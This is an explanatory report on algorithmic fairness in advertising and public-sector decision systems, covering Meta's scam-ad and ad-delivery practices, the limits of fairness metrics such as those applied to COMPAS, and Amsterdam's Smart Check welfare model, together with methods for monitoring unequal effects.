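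The documents date from 2021 to 2025. In late 2024 Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion that year, or 10% of its revenue. It also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win an auction.

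An invented example shows how this penalty could leave the most vulnerable users exposed. A shoe shop bids $1.00 for a click and a scammer bids $1.50. Their quality scores are equal, so only the first part of the formula matters. The penalty halves the scammer's bid, so it counts as $0.75.

| Viewer | Shoe advert | Scam advert | Scam advert with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never clicked on a scam | $1.00 × 2% = 2.0 cents | $1.50 × 1% = 1.5 cents | 0.75 cents |
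| Has clicked on scams before | $1.00 × 2% = 2.0 cents | $1.50 × 4% = 6.0 cents | 3.0 cents |

The scam advert still wins the auction for the person who has clicked before. Across a range of scam adverts and viewers, such a penalty would mean fewer scam adverts are shown, but would concentrate the rest on the people most likely to respond. Meta told Reuters that in tests after it introduced the penalty, scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly.

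Developers normally use a guardrail metric, a quantity that must not worsen during optimisation, to protect users while a company pursues revenue. The documents describe guardrails that protected revenue instead. A manager wrote of "specific revenue guardrails", and in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million. Meta says this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

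Restricting scams in one place can also move them elsewhere. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reprints later Reuters stories, includes Meta's findings from Taiwan and Singapore, where the law required the company to verify advertisers' identities. Verification cut scam adverts there by up to 29%. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system spent the advertiser's money on showing the same adverts more often in other countries, so nobody had to choose the new victims. A company document acknowledged that the harm moved with the adverts.

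Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said that the documents present "a selective view" of the company's approach, and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the company said that fraud made up less than 10% of revenue. Stone also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but reports are another behavioural proxy. People who do not recognise a scam will not report it, so the number of reports is a poor measure of harm to those most at risk.

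Whether this counts as unintended harm depends partly on what the company knew. The personalisation system was not designed to find victims, but the company decided to leave it unchanged after staff had described the effect. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam adverts in December 2025, while MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed a separate lawsuit in June.

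### How price skews a neutral job advert

An advertiser usually sets a budget and lets the platform buy as many clicks as it can. Suppose an employer has $1,000 for a job advert and wants men and women to see it equally. A thousand views cost $5 for men and $10 for women, because other advertisers compete harder to reach women. Both groups click once in every hundred views, so a click costs 50 cents from a man and $1 from a woman.

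If the platform shows the advert only to men, the money buys 2,000 clicks. If it shows the advert equally often to men and women, the money buys 1,333, a third fewer. A system that maximises clicks will therefore favour men until it runs out of cheap views, even though women are just as interested in the job and the system never uses anyone's sex as an input.

In a field test described in *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and aimed it equally at men and women. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Younger women missed out because advertisers value them as customers and bid up the price of reaching them. Lack of interest did not explain the difference, since women who saw the advert were at least as likely as men to click on it.

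Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, showed that predicted relevance skews delivery too. They bought Facebook adverts for different jobs and gave each the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Budget also affected who saw an advert. With the same content, the campaigns with the lowest budgets reached an audience that was over 55% male, while those with the highest budgets reached one that was under 45% male.

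Price and relevance need different remedies. An advertiser can offset a price difference by giving each group its own budget, where the platform and the law allow it, but separate budgets do not change the platform's prediction that women want cashier jobs. Low prices can also work against older people. When few advertisers compete for an audience, it is cheap to reach, so advertisers who pay little can reach it. If older Facebook users are cheap to reach, that may be part of the reason they see more clickbait.

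### Meta's system for balancing delivery

In June 2022 Meta settled a US government lawsuit over discrimination in housing adverts. Reuters (2022) reported that the company denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. According to the Justice Department, Meta stopped using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing adverts and built the Variance Reduction System. The new system adjusts bids while an advert runs, so that the mix of people who see it is closer to the mix of people who could have seen it.

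The settlement defines variance as half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The eligible share is a group's share of all advert views by the target audience in the previous 30 days, and the delivered share is its share of views of the advert being measured. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of the views and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta had to keep variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, and variance by estimated race to 10% or less for 81% of them. There is no target for age, which the US Fair Housing Act does not protect.

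Imana and colleagues found that an advert could meet the target without treating people equally. If 100 men each see an advert once and one woman sees it 100 times, each sex has half the views and the variance can be zero. The targets also count each advert equally, regardless of size. In the political adverts that the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. Meta could therefore exempt most views and still meet the target for race, although the researchers do not show that it did.

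The researchers then tested the system with 36 pairs of adverts for things such as hair care, golf and university courses. The adverts in each pair were identical except that one carried the housing label, which switches the system on. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Without the system, variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, variance fell below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The researchers had no access to Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts with the system on. This makes the system look somewhat more accurate than an independent baseline might.

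With Meta's system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.0%. In four of six comparisons using the hair advert, the system narrowed the gap between the two groups, but both saw the advert less often. In the researchers' tests, splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost.

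Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it appears much weaker. When the hair advert carried the housing label, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without any label. This part of the test used only one advert, but the pattern was consistent across three audiences. In January 2025, Meta added financial products and services to the categories that advertisers must declare (*2025 Out-of-cycle changes*, 2025).

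Court oversight of the system was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Meta does not appear to have announced whether it has changed the system since then.

### Rulings on advert delivery

European equality bodies have ruled against Meta over sex discrimination in job adverts. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook mainly showed adverts for "typically female professions" to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, tests by the campaign group Global Witness were enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. Outsiders can run such tests without seeing the algorithm.

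France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Defender gave Meta three months to report how it would make job adverts non-discriminatory. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said in the fuller version of the story carried by LexisNexis.

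The Equal Rights Center, a US civil rights group, alleges that Meta steers adverts for for-profit colleges towards Black users and adverts for public colleges towards white users. In July 2025, a D.C. Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025; month from the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*).

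Age has been an issue mainly in California, where Samantha Liapes alleged that Facebook did not show her insurance adverts because she was a woman over 40. In September 2023 a state appeal court allowed her case to proceed. "Facebook, not the advertisers, classifies users based on their age and gender," the judge wrote, as quoted in the San Francisco Chronicle's *‘Watershed decision’ says Facebook can be sued for steering ads*. The state's Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm that supports the claim. The ruling concerned Liapes's allegations, so it did not establish that older women saw fewer insurance adverts.

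The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, calls the outcome "shocking". He objects, among other things, that insurers routinely price life insurance by age and sex. That is a reasonable point about insurance, where age affects the cost of cover, but it applies much less to job adverts.

A later case shows how difficult it is to hold advertisers responsible. A Facebook user sued Woodbury University over age and sex discrimination in the delivery of its adverts, and lost on appeal in October 2025. The complaint alleged that Facebook's algorithm discriminates regardless of which audience an advertiser selects. The court held that this allegation was inconsistent with the claim that the university had helped the algorithm discriminate (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn’t Get Wanted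 (?) Ads*).

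## Why a single fairness metric can miss the harm

Meta's variance target shows how a system can pass a fairness test and still treat people unequally. Other fairness metrics have similar gaps. Each compares a single statistic between chosen groups at one point in time, and most rely on the label being correct.

### Passing on the label, failing on the goal

Suppose a council wants to find residents who need care at home. It has no record of who needs care, so it trains a model using last year's requests for help as the label. Among residents under 80, 40 in every 100 need care, and the same is true of those over 80. Everyone under 80 who needs care asks for it, but only half of the older residents who need it do, perhaps because they don't know whom to call. The model predicts perfectly who will ask.

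| Per 100 residents | Under 80 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Need care | 40 | 40 |
| Ask for care, so the model selects them | 40 | 20 |
| Errors measured against the label | 0 | 0 |
| Need care, but the model misses them | 0 | 20 |

The model is calibrated against the label, and its error rates are equal across groups, at zero. But it misses half of the older residents it should find based on need.

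Checking for selection-rate parity would reveal this gap, because the model selects 40% of one group and 20% of the other. But the check would also flag the gap if older people really did need less care, and it would have missed the biased label in the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

### Why the metrics conflict

Metrics can also contradict each other. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, because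 a group's reoffending rate, the share of its high scores that are right, its false positive rate and its false negative rate are mathematically linked.

Take a group of N people, some of whom the tool flags as high-risk.

- The base rate, p, is the share who reoffend, so pN people do.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those people whom the tool misses. It therefore flags pN(1 − FNR) people correctly.
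- Precision, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so the number of false flags is pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of false flags divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend.

N cancels out, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If an imperfect tool has the same precision and the same false negative rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so the odds of reoffending were 1.04 and 0.64. When precision and false negative rates are equal, the false positive rate is proportional to these odds, so it would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The COMPAS risk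 tool also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widened the gap.

A single fairness metric can also miss harm to an age group. A benefits office might give every application a high or low risk score and investigate the high ones. If 70% of high-scoring applications and 20% of low-scoring ones contain an error in both age groups, the score is calibrated.

| | Over 65 | Under 65 |
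|---|---|---|
| High scores | 600, of which 420 contain an error | 200, of which 140 contain an error |
| Low scores | 400, of which 80 contain an error | 800, of which 160 contain an error |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 180/500 = 36% | 60/700 = 9% |
| False negative rate | 80/500 = 16% | 160/300 = 53% |

Older applicants who filled in the form correctly are four times as likely to be investigated as younger applicants who did. Chouldechova also shows how to turn the difference between the two rates into a measure of harm, by multiplying it by the penalty a flag brings. If people who are investigated wait 30 days for payment and everyone else waits two, older applicants with correct forms wait an average of (30 − 2) × (0.36 − 0.086) = 7.7 days longer than younger ones. When a flag brings help, as in the hospital's care programme, the same error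 rates would favour the older group.

The office could set a different threshold for each group, but that creates another inequality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with the same base rates and a finer-grained score. With a common threshold of 50%, the false positive rate is 26.7% for the first group and 9.3% for the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and brings its false negative rate close to the first group's. The system then flags a person with a 30% risk in the second group but not a person with a 49% risk in the first.

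Some writers conclude that false positive rates are a poor test of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) gives the example of a calibrated tool that predicts who is tall. Because men are taller on average, the tool wrongly labels as tall a larger share of the men who are not tall than of the women who are not tall, even though it does not overestimate men's height. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate also depends on who else is in the group. If another 500 older people sent the benefits office flawless forms and got low scores, the older group's false positive rate would fall from 36% to 18%, but the same 180 people would be investigated.

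These are good reasons not to treat a gap in false positive rates as proof of a biased score. But the investigations are no less burdensome, and these reasons take the base rates as given, even though they are calculated from recorded labels. If police arrest members of one group more readily, or staff look harder for errors in its forms, label bias accounts for part of the difference in base rates between groups.

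### Groups that hide smaller groups

A metric can also miss harm because of how an auditor groups people. US age discrimination law protects workers from the age of 40, so an employer might compare applicants under and over 40. A common benchmark is the four-fifths rule from the US government's 1978 employee selection guidelines. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

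| Age | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to under-40s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| 40 and over | 1,000 | 285 | 28.5% | 0.95 |
| of whom 40 to 69 | 900 | 279 | 31% | 1.03 |
| of whom 70 and over | 100 | 6 | 6% | 0.20 |

The employer in this invented example easily passes the fairness metric, even though it selects people over 70 at a fifth of the rate for people under 40. It passes because nine-tenths of the older group are under 70, and they are selected at a slightly higher rate than people under 40.

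Narrower age bands would expose that gap, but they would not help if the harm falls on people with a particular combination of attributes. Suppose 100 people apply in each of four groups, and the employer selects 20 younger men, 40 younger women, 40 older men and 20 older women. The selection rate is 30% for men, women, younger people and older people, but the employer selects older women at half the rate of older men.

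Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one side. Their remedy, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sets it out, is to limit the largest gap across a whole collection C of subgroups:

max over c in C of |Pr(Ŷ = 1 | c(A) = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | c(A) = 0)| ≤ ε

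Here c(A) is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, and ε is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. The rate is 20% for the older women and 33% for the other three groups together, a gap of 13 percentage points.

The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, possible subgroup definitions, because a definition can require, exclude or ignore each attribute. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the subgroup with the worst violation is as hard as a learning problem that has no known fast solution in the worst case, although standard machine-learning methods often work in practice. In a 2019 follow-up, they found that common methods for making models fairer often produced models that satisfied the metric for each attribute separately but not for combinations of attributes.

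Age mattered even in the dispute about COMPAS, which had been about race. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) checked every combination of race, sex and age group among 6,781 defendants, and traced the high false positive rate among Black defendants to the younger ones.

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Its staff use search software called TalentClue to draw up shortlists for employers. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired between 2017 and 2022, which is not a significant difference. Candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group. But within that group, the agency shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women, so women's rate was just under four-fifths of men's. The records do not include qualifications or experience,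 and 24% lack the candidate's gender, so the audit establishes a difference in outcomes but not its cause.

The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Comparing selection rates among the people in the data could not reveal that older workers were missing. Galdón-Clavell could not rule out that someone had removed their records when preparing the dataset.

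### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

Many decisions pass through several systems, and an auditor may test each system separately. Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento showed in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that systems that are fair on their own may not be fair together.

For example, an employer uses a CV screen and an automated video interview, and considers only applicants who pass both. Each tool passes 50 of 100 younger applicants and 50 of 100 older ones, so each satisfies selection-rate parity exactly. The same 50 younger applicants pass both tools. Among the older applicants, the tools often reject different people, perhaps because one penalises old qualifications and the other penalises slow speech, and only 25 pass both. The employer therefore considers half of the younger applicants and a quarter of the older ones.

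Small gaps can also compound across the stages of a selection process. If three successive stages each pass older candidates at 90% of the younger candidates' rate, every stage meets the four-fifths benchmark, but the whole process fails it because older candidates get through at about 73% (0.9³) of the younger candidates' rate.

Later stages sometimes narrow an earlier gap instead. In Barcelona, age groups differed less in hiring than in shortlisting, so the gap at one stage may be larger or smaller than the final one. Galdón-Clavell divided the process there into seven stages, from an employer's request to the final choice, but could not measure them all because TalentClue's maker did not disclose how the software matches and ranks people, and the agency kept no record of the candidates a search left out.

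### Effects that come later

Selection rates measure how many people are selected, but not what happens to them afterwards. Suppose a bank lends to 50 of 100 older applicants but only to the safest 20 of 100 younger ones, then equalises the rates by lending to 30 more younger applicants. Repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 10 points, and defaulting lowers it by 20. Of the safest 20 younger borrowers, 18 repay, but only 12 of the extra 30 do, so the scores of those 30 fall by an average of 8 points.

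| Loans to younger applicants | Repaid | Defaulted | Average change in score, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | +1.4 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | −1.0 |

The bank meets the metric exactly on the day it lends, but a year later the younger group finds it harder to borrow. Parity is not always harmful. In this example, the extra loans would raise the group's average score if more than two-thirds of the new borrowers repaid. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) analyses the general case and shows that imposing a common fairness metric on a lender can raise, lower or leave unchanged a disadvantaged group's average score. The result depends on how a decision changes people's prospects, which none of the usual metrics measure. Similarly, equal death rates between age groups on the liver waiting list did not capture the harm of a longer wait.

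A fairness metric can also change when nobody is trying to improve it. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented intervention. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same period, from 18% to 9%, probably because more people were applying for each job. Halving both rates would only have halved the gap, to about three points, so something else must have changed too. An auditor who measured the gap only once would have reported a serious problem in 2017 or a minor one in 2022.

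### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into several of these problems at once when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. The city had reason to be careful, because a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, many of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

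*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) traces the city's welfare AI project from 2019, drawing on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. Caseworkers read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that a model, Smart Check, would flag fewer people and be right more often.

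The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for its developers, warns that such omissions often fail to remove bias. It advises them to identify the groups at risk and then choose a suitable metric.

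Amsterdam chose a fairness metric that Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calls the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The city reasoned that groups should bear the burden of needless investigations equally. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other metrics for the original model.

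| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. Chouldechova's formula explains the disagreement, since the figures imply that staff considered 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data worth investigating. The choice of metric also affected how serious the problem looked. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged under the city's measure, but 1.7 times as likely under the false positive rate, which counts only people whom staff had no reason to investigate.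 Every measure except the share of the group flagged also depended on staff judgements about which applications were worth investigating, which the city admitted were subjective.

The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. To correct the difference by nationality, the developers reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for the other applications. After the reweighting, the city's chosen metric was almost equal for the two groups.

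According to Lighthouse Reports, the correction substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged than other people, and this difference grew too. The city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off, the problem of combined attributes that Kearns and colleagues described.

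In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, probably because the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias reversed. Chance may have played a part, since a pilot of this size leaves few wrongly flagged people in each group.

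Accounts of the pilot differ. The City of Amsterdam says on its research website that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports, using totals the city calculated for it, found more investigations and almost no improvement in accuracy. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, so neither account is certain. The model's public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claim that it treats groups more equally than staff do.

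According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city council agreed with his decision the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### When unequal performance is not a fault in the model

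A metric can also indicate harm where there is none. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines the practice of reporting a system's performance separately for each group. It shows that even the most accurate possible model usually performs better for some groups than for others, because the groups themselves differ.

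Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 95% of patients with clear symptoms and 60% of those with ambiguous ones, whatever their age. Symptoms are clear in 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. The model's accuracy is then 88% for younger patients and 74% for older ones. The gap disappears if the evaluator compares patients with equally clear symptoms, or weights the older patients so that their mix of clear and ambiguous symptoms matches the younger group's. Pfohl and colleagues recommend such weighted comparisons alongside the usual ones.

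What an evaluator should expect depends on why the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to separate several possibilities:

- People in different groups have different features, but the same features carry the same risk for everyone, as in the example above. The best model is calibrated for every group, and comparing similar people removes the gap.
- Something unrecorded, such as living alone, gives people with the same features different risks. The best model that ignores group membership may be miscalibrated for some groups, and including it should improve the predictions.
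- A condition is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it. A model that ignores group membership then has equal error rates.
- A condition is equally common in all groups but looks different, as when an illness causes other symptoms in old age. Even the best model may have unequal error rates.

An evaluator who treats unequal error rates as proof of a flawed model therefore assumes something about the population. Explaining a gap doesn't make it harmless, since the model in the example still misdiagnoses a quarter of older patients. But the explanation affects the remedy, because a better test for ambiguous symptoms would help these patients, while retraining the model to equalise its accuracy might not.

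The analysis assumes that predicting the label accurately serves the system's purpose, so the problem in the council example remains. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that weighted and unweighted comparisons can both be invalid when the data do not represent the people the system will serve. Amsterdam's training data had this weakness because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate.

### Whether fairness is a property of algorithms

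In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), a Princeton computer scientist who also co-wrote the article on the UK liver score, argues that fairness belongs to a whole system of decisions, including the institution that makes them and the people they affect. On this view, asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is a category error, meaning that it applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing.

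Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants cannot challenge. Narayanan criticises hiring software that passes bias audits without evidence that it can identify good workers. Even a tool that picks 30% of applicants at random could pass such an audit. It selects 30% of every group, and 30% of both the good and the bad candidates within each group, so it satisfies selection-rate parity and equal error rates.

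The same score can also have different effects because of how people use it. Narayanan cites a Kentucky study in which risk scores for bail benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. The researchers attributed this to judges in mostly white rural counties relaxing their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Testing the score alone would not have revealed that difference.

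Metrics may still be worth keeping as warning signs. Narayanan accepts a version of this argument, and an earlier textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describes metrics as "at best diagnostics" and never constraints for a system to satisfy. In the essay, Narayanan also credits the algorithmic fairness movement with holding institutions to account. Meta built its system for balancing adverts, Amazon abandoned a gender-biased CV screener, and British police changed a risk tool that had flagged too many people from poorer areas. Narayanan says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action.

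Narayanan would put more effort into explanations and appeals, which matter to anyone facing a wrong decision. But people can appeal only if they know something has gone wrong. A job seeker who never sees an advert has nothing to appeal against. Comparing rates between groups can still reveal the pattern, as Global Witness's tests of Facebook's job adverts did. Galdón-Clavell's audit also suggests that the two approaches are compatible, because it uses ordinary selection ratios to study a whole process, including its human decisions.

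Amsterdam's experience gives some support to each side. A metric gave officials a reason to stop Smart Check before they used it more widely. But in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had called for the project to end. They considered it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and equal error rates would not have answered that objection. They had also objected to the use of applicants' year of birth, which the developers then removed.

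Stopping the model also returned decisions to caseworkers. The city's analysis found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

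## Methods for detecting unequal effects in a running system

Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot produced little data on each group. Operators of larger systems have more data, but they still have too little on small groups, and they may have no record of who belongs to those groups.

### Disaggregated monitoring

Disaggregated evaluation of a live system requires a log of each decision, its outcome and the user's group. The operator calculates a failure rate for every group, perhaps once a month, and compares the rates. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audit methods that uses synthetic patient records, recommends choosing which rate to compare according to how each kind of error affects people. For a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, it recommends comparing missed cases, because a missed patient goes home without extra support, while a false alarm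 mostly wastes staff time.

Suppose an automated helpline fails 10% of younger callers and 12% of older ones. Analysts usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of callers they need in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88] / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. If older people make 5% of the calls, the helpline must handle about 77,000 calls to get 3,800 from older callers. Comparing the older callers with all the younger ones, instead of an equal number of them, reduces this to about 2,200 older callers, or 43,000 calls in all. A group that makes 0.5% of the calls would still need more than 400,000, and halving the gap to be detected to one percentage point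 nearly quadruples these figures.

Comparing true positive rates takes even more data, because the calculation includes only people who had the outcome. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes a hospital dataset in which two of the racial groups had only 43 and 31 readmissions. If a model correctly predicted half the readmissions in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 23 percentage points either way. The study also reran its models under different numerical settings that should make no practical difference to a fairness audit. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that were already statistically uncertain changed, while none of the other 43 verdicts did.

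Some groups are too small for any number of refusals to be statistically significant evidence of unequal effects. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes and overall refusal rates. In a simplified version of the calculation, a system that refuses half of all applicants will refuse all four members of a group by chance 6% of the time, so four refusals out of four are not significant at the 5% level. If the system refuses 90% of applicants, even 28 refusals out of 28 are not significant.

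A report that shows no significant gap may mean that there is no disparity, that the group is too small to reveal one, or that the auditor examined the wrong features. Roy and colleagues point out that the printed result looks the same in each case. They also tested a diagnostic for the cause of a disparity. It was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong list of proxy variables, it missed all 48 disparities that came from the model, with no sign of an error.

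The quality of monitoring also depends on how well the recorded outcome reflects the system's goal. A helpline evaluated by its containment rate, for example, also needs a separate measure of the goal, such as follow-up calls to a random sample of users. The sample-size formula also applies to these calls, which cost far more than log entries.

### A/B tests read for inequality

Monitoring can show that older users fare worse, but not whether a particular design change is the reason. An A/B test can show this because it randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Analysts record each user's version and a metric such as visits, then usually calculate the difference between the two versions' averages.

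The simplest way to look for unequal effects is to calculate that difference separately for older and younger users, but this takes a lot of data. If the two groups are equally large, detecting a difference between the effects on them takes four times as many users as detecting an average effect of the same size. If older people are 5% of users, it takes 21 times as many.

Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe a method from LinkedIn that doesn't require group labels. They calculate the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality, for each version and compare the two. For n users with metric values x₁ to xₙ:

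A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / [(1/n) Σ xᵢ]

The index is 0 when every user has the same value and rises as the values spread out. The parameter ε (here any value except 1) expresses how much the company dislikes inequality.

Suppose ten users of the old version each visit ten times a month. Of ten users of the new version, eight visit 12 times and two visit twice. The average is still ten, so an A/B test that compares averages shows no effect. The Atkinson index, with its inequality-aversion parameter ε set to 0.5, rises from 0 to 0.067. This means that someone with that level of aversion to inequality would give up 6.7% of all visits to have the rest spread equally.

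To choose ε, the researchers ask a decision-maker to imagine running a site on course for a million visits a week, 95% of them from the more active half of its users. Engineers could reduce that share to 70%, but total visits would fall. The lowest total the decision-maker would accept in exchange determines ε. If it is about 750,000 visits, ε is 0.5.

LinkedIn's analysts calculated the index for all the company's experiments, and each month they met the owners of the experiments that had changed it most. After more than a year and thousands of experiments, Saint-Jacques and colleagues reported that changes with no average effect often affected some users, and that the effects on inequality were often unintended. One change, which promoted a particular feature, did no harm on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Improvements to an app for slow connections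 increased average use and reduced inequality. To protect confidentiality, the researchers multiplied the published effect sizes for their main example, instant notifications of new jobs, by a random number, so outsiders cannot tell how large those effects were.

An experiment can also reduce inequality among its participants while increasing it across the site. If the experiment includes only moderately and highly active users and benefits only the moderately active, the gap between those two groups narrows, but inactive users fall further behind. The researchers therefore also estimate the index for the whole membership.

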